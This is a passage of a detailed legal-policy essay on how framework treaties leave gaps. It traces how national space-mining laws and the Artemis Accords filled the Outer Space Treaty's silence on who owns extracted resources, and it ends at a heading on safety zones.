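# How gaps in framework agreements get filled: space resources and the outlook for AI accords

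## Framework agreements and the Outer Space Treaty's silence on resources

A framework agreement is an international agreement, binding or not, that sets general principles and leaves the detailed rules for later. One of the best known is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its seventeen articles ban nuclear weapons from orbit, open the Moon to every country and forbid any nation to claim it, but they don't settle whether a company that mines ice or metal there owns what it extracts. For decades that hardly mattered, because nobody could mine anything in space. Since 2015, a few national laws and then a coalition led by the United States have provided an answer, while talks on the question continue at the United Nations. Governments are now writing framework agreements on artificial intelligence that also contain loosely worded clauses, and the long, well-documented history of space resources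 shows what can happen to such clauses after an agreement is signed.

A gap is a question that an agreement does not settle. Negotiators can leave one in four ways:

- Silence means that the text has no provision on the matter. The Outer Space Treaty has no explicit provision on extracting resources, as Osada (2022), in *Governance of Space Resources Activities*, points out.
- Vagueness means that there is a provision but its words fit several answers. Article I of the same treaty makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", a phrase that no article defines.
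- Deferral means that the parties agree to settle the matter later. In the Moon Agreement of 1979 they put off the rules for lunar mining until mining is about to become feasible.
- Exclusion means that the parties name the question and set it aside. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 nobody may make a new territorial claim and nobody has to give up an old one, so the ownership of Antarctica stays outside the bargain.

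A deferral includes at least a loose plan to return to the issue, and an exclusion defines what is left out. Silence and vagueness do neither, which leaves more room for whoever acts first. They can also be hard to tell apart. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't mention mining, but its terms "use" and "appropriation" may or may not cover it.

### Why negotiators leave gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete when it has no rule for some future situations. They expect most contracts to be incomplete, since foreseeing every situation and negotiating a rule for each takes more effort than it is worth. Giovanni Maggi and Robert Staiger applied this idea to trade agreements in a 2011 paper, *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements*. In their model, governments can write a rigid rule, write a vague one or stay silent. They also choose how much power to give a tribunal,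 which may interpret vague terms, fill gaps or override a clear rule that no longer fits. The two choices depend on each other, because leaving a gap is less risky when the parties trust whoever will fill it.

To reach agreement, the countries drafting the Outer Space Treaty left much of the detail for later. A 28-nation legal subcommittee of COPUOS, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, drafted most of the treaty in Geneva in the summer of 1966. Dembling and Arons, NASA lawyers who followed the talks, report in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967) that the delegates debated whether to write general principles or specific rules, and chose principles because they wanted "maximum results in a minimum time". Detailed drafts on rescuing astronauts and paying for damage were already far along, but the delegates put one broad article on each subject into the treaty and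 left the rest to separate agreements.

The second motive was uncertainty about technology. Seven months before Sputnik, the first satellite, the US Navy's chief lawyer Chester Ward compared space law to a highway code drafted by people who had never seen a modern car. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, places Ward in a school of government lawyers who wanted to know the facts before writing the law. Their opponents feared that waiting would make the law come too late, as they thought it had for the atomic bomb.

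To study how treaties cope with this kind of uncertainty, Barbara Koremenos coded 234 agreements for *The Continent of International Law* (2016). They were drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection and covered economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half had a clause on settling disputes. Where the parties were unsure about future conditions, they more often added an expiry date or an escape clause, which let them revisit the bargain once they knew more. The Outer Space Treaty has no dispute settlement clause, expiry date, escape clause or scheduled review. A state may leave on a year's notice, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Romania's delegate suggested an optional protocol sending disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the treaty went ahead without one.

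Agreed wording can also hide a disagreement. The Soviet Union wanted space to be free for all states "without discrimination of any kind". Britain had accepted these words to reach agreement, but its delegate told the subcommittee on 4 August 1966 that his government did not fully understand what they meant there or why they were needed (United Nations, *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting*, 1966).

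Whether such compromises achieve anything is hard to test, because negotiators soften exactly the clauses that governments dislike. Low compliance could then come from the soft wording or from the dislike. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, published by Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram in 2016, gets around this problem by studying the Paris Principles of 1991, a non-binding text on how to design national human rights bodies that governments had almost no chance to weaken. Across 107 such bodies and 22 safeguards, democracies and authoritarian states alike followed the firm terms closely. On the flexibly worded tasks, authoritarian states made no effort or cut back. A soft clause had about the same effect as no clause. Human rights bodies are very different from space mining, but the result suggests that a phrase like "for the benefit of all countries" may not change conduct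 by itself.

### What the treaty provides

Four articles of the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, commonly called the Outer Space Treaty, are relevant to mining. Article I allows all states to explore and use outer space freely, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, with free access to every area. They must do so for the benefit and in the interests of all countries, whatever their level of development.

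Article II sets out the rule of non-appropriation in a single sentence: outer space is "not subject to national appropriation", whether a state claims sovereignty, acts "by means of use or occupation" or tries some other method.

Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. According to Dula (1979), the Soviet text of 1962 would have forbidden free enterprise in space, so Article VI was a considerable opening for companies. Article IX requires states to act with due regard to the interests of other states. A state that has reason to believe its plans could cause harmful interference must consult before going ahead.

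Suppose a company lands a drill near the lunar south pole, extracts a tonne of ice and sells it as raw material for rocket fuel. Landing and drilling look like "use", which the treaty permits. But the company must own the ice to sell it, and Article II rules out appropriation by means of use. If that ban covers only the place, the company may own the ice once it is extracted, though not the ground it came from; if the ban also covers the material, the sale is unlawful. Osada observes that Article II refers to the Moon and other celestial bodies, meaning areas, and does not mention the resources in them. Lawyers still dispute which reading is right.

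The other articles raise more questions without settling this one. Article I contains no formula for sharing the proceeds. Article IX creates a duty to consult but no veto, so a worried state may request talks, but drilling can go ahead afterward. In 1962 the Soviet Union had proposed a stronger rule, under which any measure that might hinder other countries would need their prior agreement. Its delegate recalled the proposal at another Geneva meeting, according to the United Nations record.

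Article VI matters most for what came later, because under it a company cannot lawfully mine the Moon unless a government authorises the activity and determines that it conforms to the treaty. That government must therefore take a position on a question the treaty's negotiators left open, possibly long before any international body does.

### What delegates said about resources before 1967

The UN first considered space resources in 1959. Its ad hoc committee on outer space recognized that exclusive claims to celestial bodies could cause serious problems, and it raised the possibility of some form of international administration. But it thought settlement and extensive exploitation of resources were unlikely in the near future, and concluded that neither needed priority.

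By 1963 the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had each proposed a version of what became Article II. The Soviet text covered only sovereignty. The British one also barred "exclusive use by any State", and the American one ruled out "national appropriation". The General Assembly merged the three in its Declaration of Legal Principles, adopted unanimously that December, and the treaty repeats the result almost word for word.

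The treaty's drafters had broader wording available than "national appropriation". The Institut de Droit International (1963), a learned society of international lawyers, resolved that celestial bodies were not subject to "any kind of appropriation". The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, used similar language in his May 1966 letter asking the General Assembly to take up a treaty. The draft that Moscow submitted two weeks later returned to "national appropriation", the wording of the General Assembly's 1963 declaration.

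A Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon early in 1966, and an American one followed. Diplomats felt rushed because they worried that astronauts might land before any law was agreed. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a State Department position paper warned that territorial claims would restrict national freedom of access, exploitation and research. The US government was therefore already thinking about mining, and wanted to prevent other countries' territorial claims from restricting it.

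The subcommittee met fifteen times between 12 July and 4 August, according to the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966). The delegates spent a few minutes on Article II and longer on the word "use", where minerals did come up. France's delegate argued that "use" meant exploitation, citing weather research and telecommunications as existing examples and extracting minerals from the Moon as a possible one. Dembling and Arons report that most delegations seemed to agree.

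Delegates discussed property separately, mostly on the last day in Geneva. Austria's delegate found the idea of non-appropriation a little vague. Australia's delegate agreed with France that the text did not make clear that nobody could acquire property rights in space. But Brazil's delegate said that space was now closed to appropriation by any "State, entity or individual". Belgium's delegate said that the article used some terms unknown in Belgian law, and hoped the subcommittee would clarify them once discoveries and experiments allowed.

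The Belgian delegate also noted, in a remark lawyers have quoted ever since, that several delegations had taken non-appropriation to cover private titles to property as well as sovereignty, "apparently without contradiction". Osada, relying on an earlier scholar, treated the remark as unconfirmed because the document was missing from the published file. The UN's digital library now has the document, and it contains the quoted words. The delegate was taking note of an interpretation that others had put forward and nobody had visibly opposed, so the remark is weaker than its reputation suggests.

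Japan came closest to a rule on resources when it proposed that states take the greatest care to conserve the natural resources and environment of celestial bodies. The space powers declined, and Japan's delegate suspected they feared the amendment "might tie their hands". He called the fear groundless but dropped the amendment in a spirit of co-operation.

These delegates largely agreed that "use" could include mining, and several believed or hoped that nobody could own any part of the Moon, but nobody in these exchanges asked who would own the minerals once they were mined. France came close to asking at the General Assembly later in 1966, when its representative predicted that the principles would be harder to apply to exploitation, where simple occupation would have to be distinguished from appropriation. The General Assembly endorsed the text unanimously that December, and it entered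 into force on 10 October 1967, according to UNOOSA, the UN's space office. Outsiders noticed the gap right away. In a moot court problem written for law students in 1967 and preserved by ILSA, the International Law Students Association, France and the United States fight over mineral samples taken from the Moon.

### Was the vagueness deliberate?

Some writers argue that the great powers left the treaty vague on purpose. The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty was a strategically calculated move* calls the vagueness "not a flaw but a design feature". It argues that states expecting to gain from space would not bind themselves on technologies and markets they could not yet foresee. The essay relies on realist theory, which explains treaties by national power and interest, and cites no negotiating record. Its account of the text is also shaky in places, as when it treats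 Article XV, the amendment clause, as a mere recommendation, although the clause specifies exactly how an amendment takes effect.

The record partly supports the claim. Negotiators openly and deliberately chose general principles over detailed rules. Washington valued the freedom to exploit, and Japan's delegate believed that Japan's amendment failed for a related reason. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, pressed for a quick treaty partly to keep awkward subjects, above all communications satellites, out of it. Delegates also explicitly warned that "appropriation" was unclear, but the word was kept unchanged.

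American officials were ready to take advantage of another vague clause before the treaty took effect. At hearings in 1967, senators asked Arthur Goldberg, who had led the American delegation, whether Article I would oblige the United States to share its communications satellites. Goldberg replied in effect that the article stated general goals and that particular satellites would need separate agreements. The Foreign Relations Committee then recorded its understanding that the country could still decide for itself how to share the benefits of its space activities. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none.

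The evidence is thinner for resources in particular. A drafter who wanted to protect a right to mine would probably not have copied a sentence from 1963 and spent only a few minutes on it. The hard bargaining in 1966 was about inspecting bases on the Moon and about stations for tracking satellites. The Soviet delegate explained Article II broadly, as a ban on national claims through any human activity, which does not suggest that he was guarding an ambiguity. If the silence was meant to keep mining legal, it is also odd that so many delegations thought the article ruled out private property altogether. Japan's remark is a suspicion about motives, and it concerned conservation, not ownership.

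The negotiators most likely kept the treaty general on purpose, and tolerated its silence on who owns extracted material without having planned it. Nobody needed an answer in 1966, raising the question would have slowed a treaty that both superpowers wanted before the Moon landing, and the states best placed to mine had no reason to raise it. This distinction helps somewhat in forecasting, because powerful states will probably defend a gap they designed. If they only tolerated it, the gap is likely to stay open until somebody has a practical reason to close it, and that party will tend to write the first answer.

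### Three routes for filling a gap

States can fill a gap by three routes. On the national route, a government uses its own laws, licences and contracts. On the coalition route, some states agree on a text and let others join on the founding states' terms. On the multilateral route, all the parties, or the members of a UN body, negotiate the rule together. They may produce a new treaty, but often they produce soft law, meaning agreed texts that guide conduct without being legally binding.

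Space lawyers long regarded the multilateral route as the normal one. Brian Israel (2019), in *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, likens the Outer Space Treaty to a constitution because its principles rule out some answers and leave the rest to negotiation. When satellites began to photograph other countries' territory, COPUOS negotiated for a decade and produced a set of non-binding principles, which the General Assembly adopted unanimously in 1986. After this agreement, the United States extended the principles to its own companies in a 1992 law.

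With space resources, the order was reversed, and national legislatures took sides on an unsettled question before the UN had answered it. Israel, a lawyer, expects this to happen more as private missions attempt things that no government has done. Where the law is made affects its content. In treaty talks, companies and legislators lobby the foreign ministry's lawyers. In a parliament, those lawyers are often one interest group among many, and respect for the treaty is one more interest to weigh. Israel knew both settings because he had worked for the State Department and for Planetary Resources, an asteroid-mining company that stood to gain from the new law.

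COPUOS decides by consensus and had 95 members by 2019. Osada gives its slowness as one reason the United States bypassed it in 2020 and negotiated with one partner at a time on the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. Work outside COPUOS is still connected to work inside it, because the officials who advise a legislature on the treaty also sit in the committee. Brian Israel thinks states could still reach a multilateral deal once mining is close enough for them to need one. National laws would then have to adjust to it.

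A forecaster can start with what each route has produced and how many states accept it, then judge whether that amounts to a settled rule or only to the position of those who moved first. Gaps in other treaties show how often each route prevails and under what conditions. It makes sense to put odds on a clause that nobody has filled only after studying those cases.

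## National laws on space resources

Since 2015, six countries have passed laws that cover mining in space. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan give a company ownership of what it extracts. Brazil and Italy require a licence to mine, but their laws have no clause on who owns the extracted material, although writers on space mining often list all six countries together.

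### The United States, 2015

The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act became US law on 25 November 2015. Its provision on resource rights, section 51303 of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* title, allows US citizens engaged in commercial recovery to possess, own, transport, use and sell any asteroid resource or space resource they obtain, subject to applicable law and the country's international obligations. The term "citizen" includes American companies.

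NASA Watch's *Can Congress Authorize Mining On Asteroids?* quotes an earlier, blunter House bill, under which asteroid resources "are the property of the entity that obtained them". NASA Watch asked how Congress could grant rights on bodies outside its jurisdiction. The final wording partly meets that objection because it gives an entitlement to Americans, whom Congress can regulate wherever they work, rather than declaring the legal status of the resources themselves. American courts would have to respect that entitlement, but Chinese or Russian courts would not have to.

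In section 403 of the same Act, Congress addressed the treaty's ban on national appropriation by declaring that the United States was not asserting "sovereignty or sovereign or exclusive rights or jurisdiction" over any celestial body, or ownership of one. The declaration is a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion with no legal force. The three later ownership laws contain no equivalent declaration.

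The Space Review finds it unclear what the Act allows anyone to own. The Act defines a space resource as an abiotic (non-living) resource "in situ", meaning in its original place, which could also describe land. The risk that a company could claim land seems small, because the entitlement covers only resources the company has obtained, and drilling into a crater does not amount to obtaining it. But the Act has no rule on when ice counts as obtained, which could be when the drill reaches it or only once it is in a tank.

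Congress granted rights to space resources before deciding who would license mining. The section just before the U.S. Code's *Asteroid resource and space resource rights* required the president to report on the powers the government would need for "authorization and continuing supervision", a phrase from the Outer Space Treaty, and on how to divide the work among federal agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration reviews a payload when it licenses a launch, but the 2015 Act gave no agency the job of supervising what happens on the Moon afterward.

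### Luxembourg, 2017

According to The Space Review's *Luxembourg's law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship*, Luxembourg's parliament adopted its law on 13 July 2017, after the government amended an earlier draft in response to a negative opinion from the Council of State, which reviews bills. Article 1 of the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017) reads in full, "Space resources are capable of being owned." The French original says "susceptibles d'appropriation", which some English translations render as "capable of being appropriated". That wording is awkwardly close to the treaty's word for what nations may not do. Chambers' *Luxembourg law on the exploration and use of space resources* reports that the legislators relied partly on an analogy with the high seas, where people may take resources without appropriating the sea.

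The other seventeen articles set up a strict licensing system. The applicant must be a company with its registered office and central administration in Luxembourg. It must name every shareholder with 10 per cent or more (or, if there are none, its twenty largest), have at least two experienced managers, submit a risk assessment and show how it would cover the risks. The application fee is between 5,000 and 500,000 euros. The ministers for the economy and for space grant the authorisation and supervise the mission. They must withdraw the authorisation if the company doesn't use it within 36 months. Mining without authorisation can lead to five years in prison.

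Luxembourg's law does not repeat the American disclaimer of sovereignty. Article 2 requires operators to comply with the country's international obligations, so it would conflict with Article 1 if an international court ruled that the treaty forbids private ownership.

### The United Arab Emirates, 2019 to 2025

The Emirati parliament passed a general space bill in January 2019. Emirates 24/7's *UAE Parliament passes draft law regulating space sector* stressed the sector's role in stimulating the economy. The resulting law, Federal Law No. 12 of 2019, covered space resources but left the conditions for permits to the cabinet. The cabinet addressed ownership four years later. Under Article 7 of the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (19) of 2023 Concerning the Space Resources Regulations* (2023), an authorised operator may own, buy, sell, trade, transport, store, use or dispose of what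 it extracts.

The United Arab Emirates has since replaced both texts. *Federal Decree by Law No. (46) of 2023* (2023) repealed the 2019 law and kept existing regulations in force until the government replaced them. The cabinet did so in November 2025 with *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations* (2025). Article 6 of the resolution keeps the ownership clause almost unchanged.

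Another clause that survived goes beyond ownership of extracted material. The UAE Space Agency keeps a database of the purpose, place and duration of each mission it authorises, and may use it to "determine priority rights at the national level". A priority right would presumably let one operator work a site ahead of another. The clause applies only to operators under Emirati law, but it comes closer than anything else in the six laws to allocating places, which the treaty most clearly bans.

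In July 2026 the UAE Space Agency gave everyone working in the country's space sector 90 days to obtain the licences required by a 2023 law, according to Aletihad's *UAE Space Agency announces 90-day grace period for space sector entities* (2026).

### Japan, 2021

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed its space resources law on 15 June 2021. The lunar lander company ispace (2021) thanked a cross-party group of Diet members for the law. Under Article 5 of the *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities for Exploring and Developing Space* (Japanese Law Translation, 2021), a company owns the space resources it possesses "with the intention to own them", if it mined them according to its approved plan. This closely follows the rule in Japan's Civil Code on ownerless movable things, such as wild fish.

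A company that controls a spacecraft from a Japanese facility already needs a licence under the Space Activities Act of 2016. If it intends to mine, it must add a plan giving the purpose, period, place and method. The prime minister decides on the application after consulting the economy minister, then publishes the operator's name and the main points of the plan. The government may withhold details if publishing them would unjustly harm the operator. Publication is meant to prevent disputes by letting foreign governments find out where Japanese companies intend to mine.

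Article 6 of the Japanese Act prohibits applying it in ways that unjustly harm other states' freedom to explore and use space. Article 7 commits the government to work for internationally harmonised rules while giving due consideration to Japanese competitiveness. *Japan Shifts to Next-Generation Space Transportation Regulation With Space Activities Act Amendment* (Suetomi, 2026) reports that the government approved a bill in March 2026 to amend the underlying Space Activities Act.

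### Brazil, 2024, and Italy, 2025

The Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 14.946, de 31 de julho de 2024* (2024) lists "exploração de recursos espaciais" as a regulated activity. "Exploração" can mean either exploration or exploitation. The Brazilian Space Agency issues the licences, and under Article 16 a licence gives its holder only the right to carry out the licensed activity. The articles on licensing, operators' duties and liability don't cover ownership of mined resources. The law therefore doesn't contradict the Brazilian delegate's 1966 position against private appropriation.

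Italy went slightly further in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni in materia di economia dello spazio* (2025), which expressly defines space activity to include the extraction and use of natural resources, "in conformity with" legal instruments adopted internationally. An operator applies for authorisation through the Italian Space Agency, and the prime minister or a delegated minister must decide within 120 days. Anyone who operates without authorisation faces three to six years in prison. The provisions on authorisation and liability give the operator no title to the resources.

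Italy's liability rules also have a gap that matters for mining. An operator must compensate people harmed on the ground or in aircraft, normally up to 100 million euros per accident, but Blueconomy's *La legge nazionale sulla Space Economy* (2026) notes that the law does not regulate an operator's liability for damage in outer space. Any damage that two companies working the same lunar crater did to each other would most likely happen there.

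Mak (2025), in *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements*, writes that Italy requires operators to share benefits with developing nations, and cites Article 4 for Italy's provisions on resources. However, Article 4 covers permits and fees, and the technical and financial requirements that follow it do not include a duty to share benefits.

Newer space laws have not clearly added to the list of national laws on space resources. Norway's new Space Activities Act took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Chambers' *Space Law 2026* (2026). *Law on Space Activities. New legal framework for the Polish space sector* (2026) reports that Poland's parliament passed the country's first space act in March 2026. Both laws cover space activities in general and were not written specifically for mining.

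| Law | Right granted | Who may apply | Licensing body | Supervision | Liability | Wording on sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | To own, use and sell resources obtained | US citizens, including companies | None named for mining | Left to a later report | Nothing specific to mining | Disclaims sovereignty over, and ownership of, any celestial body |
| Luxembourg, 2017 | Resources can be owned | Companies based in Luxembourg | Ministers for the economy and space | The same ministers | Operator fully responsible | No disclaimer; operators must respect international obligations |
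| UAE, 2019, revised 2023 and 2025 | To own, trade and use extracted resources | Nationals, local companies, foreign companies active there | UAE Space Agency | The agency, with inspections and annual reports | Limited for licensed operators, unlimited for unlicensed ones | No disclaimer; "without prejudice" to international obligations |
| Japan, 2021 | Ownership through possession under an approved plan | Anyone controlling a spacecraft from a Japanese facility | Prime minister | Under the Space Activities Act | Under the Space Activities Act | No disclaimer; no unjust harm to other states' interests |
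| Brazil, 2024 | To carry out the licensed activity | Operators with legal representation in Brazil | Brazilian Space Agency | The agency, with access to sites | Operator up to a set limit, then the state | No disclaimer; operators must respect space treaties |
| Italy, 2025 | To carry out the authorised activity | Anyone operating from Italy; Italians abroad | Prime minister or delegated minister | Italian Space Agency | Capped for damage on Earth and to aircraft | No disclaimer; extraction must conform to international instruments |

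### How a licence settles ownership

If the company that wants to sell ice from the lunar south pole set up in Luxembourg, it would need the ministers' authorisation under Article VI. If they approved the mine, they would be accepting that mining is a permitted "use" of the Moon, even if they never published a legal opinion.

Under Article 1 of Luxembourg's space resources law, space resources can be owned. A Luxembourg judge could apply that article if a buyer refused to pay a company for ice it had mined, or if someone disputed a bank's claim to the ice as security for a loan. The company can therefore raise money before any international body has interpreted the Outer Space Treaty. Other governments may then worry that their own space companies will move, and pass similar laws to keep them or attract new ones.

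The statutes follow this sequence to varying degrees. Luxembourg and Japan follow it closely, each with a licensing law that includes a sentence on ownership. The United States began with ownership and postponed licensing. In the United Arab Emirates, parliament passed a licensing law and the cabinet added ownership by regulation, which is quicker to pass and repeal than a statute. Brazil and Italy have so far provided only for licensing. Their governments can approve a mine, but a judge deciding who owns the ice would have to rely on general property law and a treaty that doesn't mention the subject.

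A government can pass its own law on space resources quickly because it needs no other country's consent at any stage. However, the law applies only to that government's courts and companies, and whether it breaches the treaty is a separate question.

### Did the later countries copy the first?

Neither the Brazilian nor the Italian law grants ownership of space resources, the central feature of the United States and Luxembourg laws. The trade website article *Global Push for Space Mining Rules Gains Momentum* (2025) describes the two newer laws as modelled on the earlier ones, which is hard to reconcile with their texts. The feature they share with Luxembourg's law is licensing, which the treaty has required of every party since 1967. The Italian government's explanation of its bill, in the Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni in materia di economia dello spazio* (2024), presents it as a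 measure for the whole space economy, linked to the national budget.

The evidence for Luxembourg is mixed, but its motive was clearly economic. The Luxembourg Space Agency's press release *Luxembourg is the first European nation to offer a legal framework* (2017) called the law a key action in a wider economic strategy, and the economy minister told The Global Legal Post that it reinforced the country's position as a European hub. Engineering News' *Luxembourg leads Europe with new space mining law* reported that two American asteroid-mining firms, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, had already opened subsidiaries there when parliament voted.

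Luxembourg followed the American lead on ownership but based the rest of its law largely on its own experience of licensing banks and broadcasters. The commentary in the government's *Draft law on the exploration and use of space* (2016) discusses the property article of the Civil Code, in force since 1804, and refers to the country's 1993 law on the financial sector. It also takes a 1991 law on electronic media as a precedent for setting conditions on each mission. The vetting of shareholders and the phrase "sound and prudent operation" resemble banking regulation.

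Japan did something similar with its Civil Code. The Emirati regulation resembles the American section more closely and has a similar list of things an owner may do, but it also includes priority rights and a mission database, which the American section lacks. Countries copied the aim of attracting business much more than they copied the wording.

There has not been much of a race either. Eleven years after the American law, four states grant ownership, out of 117 parties to the treaty by Mak's count. The companies that Luxembourg attracted in the first years did not last as asteroid miners. Luxembourg invested public money in Planetary Resources, which a blockchain company bought in 2018, and Deep Space Industries was sold soon afterward. By then, a government deciding whether to pass its own ownership law would have seen little evidence that such a law attracts a lasting industry.

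### How governments and companies have used the rights

The United States soon found that a national law was not enough. In an executive order of 6 April 2020, President Trump noted continuing uncertainty about the right to recover and use space resources, and blamed it partly on the Moon Agreement, which only 17 of the 95 members of COPUOS had ratified. He declared that the United States did not view outer space as a global commons, and instructed the secretary of state to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary international law. Customary international law is unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe it is legally required.

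The order called for negotiations with other countries on joint statements and arrangements supporting public and private mining, but it gave companies no new rights. The Artemis Accords followed six months later.

NASA meanwhile set out to create a sale. In September 2020 it invited companies from any country to collect between 50 and 500 grams of lunar soil, photograph it and transfer ownership to NASA where it lay. The agency's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, openly presented the purchase as a way to establish that companies could extract and trade space resources. That December NASA chose four offers:

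- Lunar Outpost, of Colorado, for $1.
- ispace, of Tokyo, for $5,000.
- ispace Europe, its Luxembourg subsidiary, for $5,000.
- Masten Space Systems, of California, for $15,000.

The contracts totalled $25,001, far below the cost of any lunar mission. The companies were already planning to fly for other reasons, so the prices are almost no guide to what lunar soil is worth. NASA agreed to pay 10 per cent on signing (ten cents for Lunar Outpost), 10 per cent at launch and the rest on delivery.

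The contracts led to the first real use of the new laws. On 4 November 2022 the Japanese government issued ispace the first licence under the 2021 Act, for a mission that included the sale to NASA. The lander crashed in April 2023. Under Article 5, an operator owns mined material only once it possesses it, so ispace never acquired ownership of any under the licence. Luxembourg authorised ispace Europe's small rover under the 2017 law, but the rover was lost in June 2025 when ispace's second lander crashed.

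The American sellers did not deliver either. Masten filed for bankruptcy in 2022. Lunar Outpost's rover reached the Moon in March 2025, but the lander carrying it tipped over and the rover could not get out. By the end of 2025, NASA had not received any of the soil it had ordered.

Lunar material collected by a state has been sold without the need for any of these laws. In 1993 Sotheby's auctioned three tiny fragments that the Soviet probe Luna 16 had brought back in 1970. The Soviet government had given them to the widow of Sergei Korolev, its chief rocket designer. They sold for $442,500, and for $855,000 at a second auction in 2018.

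Buyers have nevertheless begun to order material that nobody has yet mined. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy three litres of lunar helium-3, a gas used in refrigeration at very low temperatures, from the Seattle start-up Interlune, with delivery due by April 2029.

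## The Artemis Accords as a coalition rule

The Artemis Accords are a short set of non-binding principles for exploring and using the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. They are named after NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Eight governments signed on 13 October 2020. Four of them, the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, are the countries whose laws now give companies ownership of what they mine in space. The others were Australia, Britain, Canada and Italy. The Accords had 78 signatories by the end of October 2026.

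The Accords let the United States gather other governments' support for the legal premise behind these laws without amending the Outer Space Treaty or waiting for consensus in COPUOS.

### How the United States wrote and offered the text

In early May 2020, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was drafting an agreement on lunar mining, and ten days later NASA announced the Accords. NASA, the State Department and the National Space Council, a White House body, wrote the draft and showed it to several governments. At that stage they had a series of bilateral agreements in mind. The National Space Society's *NASA’s Artemis Accords Engage International Partners* describes a framework for international agreements that would allow mining. A slide presentation from the same year, which UNOOSA keeps on its website, said that partners "will agree to follow NASA's example" in publishing scientific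 data.

By October the Americans had divided the plan into two stages. Every partner would sign the same political text, and those that wanted to contribute to Artemis would then negotiate binding agreements of their own.

The founding partners had some chance to comment on the wording, but later countries have had much less. Under Section 13 of NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a state joins by sending its signature to the US government "for addition to this text". There is no procedure for amending the text or joining with reservations.

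### What signing commits a state to

The signatories describe the Accords as a "political commitment" and agreed that the text is not eligible for registration with the United Nations under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which covers the registration of treaties. A state that ignored the Accords would break a promise to its partners but not a treaty. Deplano (2021) points out in *The Artemis Accords* that the Accords also lack a procedure for settling disputes, an institution to oversee them and any provision on sharing benefits, which she calls a significant flaw.

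Under Section 1, the principles of the Artemis Accords apply to the work of civil space agencies, and governments extend them to companies mainly through contracts. A company that mines lunar ice for NASA would have to follow them, but most of the text would not clearly apply if the company mined for private customers under a Luxembourg licence.

The binding duties come from separate agreements between governments or agencies. Section 2 requires little of these agreements, but it lists what they should contain: a reference to the Accords, provisions for putting the principles into practice, and terms on liability, intellectual property and the transfer of goods and technical data. If two governments commit in such an agreement to warn each other before landing near the other's equipment, they turn a loose principle into a legal obligation between them.

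Japan and the United States signed a binding framework agreement on space cooperation in January 2023. In a follow-up arrangement in April 2024, Japan agreed to supply and operate a pressurised lunar rover, and NASA agreed to carry two Japanese astronauts to the Moon's surface. Japan therefore has much more to lose from falling out with NASA over the rules than a signatory with no part in Artemis.

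NASA has not always required countries to sign the Accords before contributing to Artemis. Deplano notes that the European Space Agency agreed in 2020 to provide two modules for a planned station in lunar orbit, and that Germany was helping to build the Artemis crew capsule. Germany did not sign the Accords until September 2023.

### Which parts restate the treaty

Deplano, a lecturer in law at the University of Leicester, finds most of the Accords uncontroversial. The signatories repeat the Outer Space Treaty's rules on peaceful purposes and helping astronauts in distress, and refer to its article on sharing information about space activities. They promise to decide which of them will register each spacecraft, as a 1975 convention already requires. The sections on compatible equipment and orbital debris have no direct counterpart in the treaty, but space agencies already followed similar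 practices. Compatible equipment dates back at least to 1975, when an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz.

In Section 9, the signatories state their intention to preserve historic landing sites and hardware, which the treaty does not specifically address. Section 10, on resources, and Section 11, on avoiding interference, instead interpret the treaty, and most of the legal argument has been about these two.

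### Section 10: extraction and appropriation

The four paragraphs of Section 10 use verbs of different strength. In the first, the signatories "note" that using space resources can benefit humankind by supporting safe and sustainable operations, which commits them to nothing.

The signatories give their interpretation in the second paragraph. They begin with the condition that extraction should comply with the Outer Space Treaty and support safe and sustainable activities. They then "affirm" that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II, and add that contracts and other legal instruments should be consistent with the treaty. The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that a particular mine might be appropriation, for instance if a state used it to keep everyone else out of a crater. The paragraph does not mention ownership or sale.

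In the third paragraph, the signatories "commit" to informing the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their extraction activities. This commitment applies the treaty's general reporting duty to mining. In the fourth, they "intend" to use their experience to help develop international rules, including in COPUOS, where drafts have since included some of the Accords' wording.

Section 10 removes one objection to the company's sale of lunar ice, because seventy-eight governments have accepted that digging up the ice doesn't automatically breach Article II. The company's title would still come from Luxembourg's law, and a signatory without such a law has not promised to recognise that title.

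Lawyers treat what parties do after signing a treaty, known as subsequent practice, as evidence of what the treaty means. In 2021 Deplano judged Section 10 to be weak evidence. She found its second paragraph partly circular, because it makes lawful extraction depend on compliance with the treaty it is supposed to clarify, and she thought eight signatures were too few to carry much weight. Her reasoning is a little uneven, since she first finds nothing in the Accords that points to an agreed interpretation and later calls the same paragraph an unequivocal common understanding with unclear contours. She expected her point about the number of signatures to need another look, and it now does. Her criticism that the clause is unspecific still stands because the wording has not changed.

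### Section 11: safety zones

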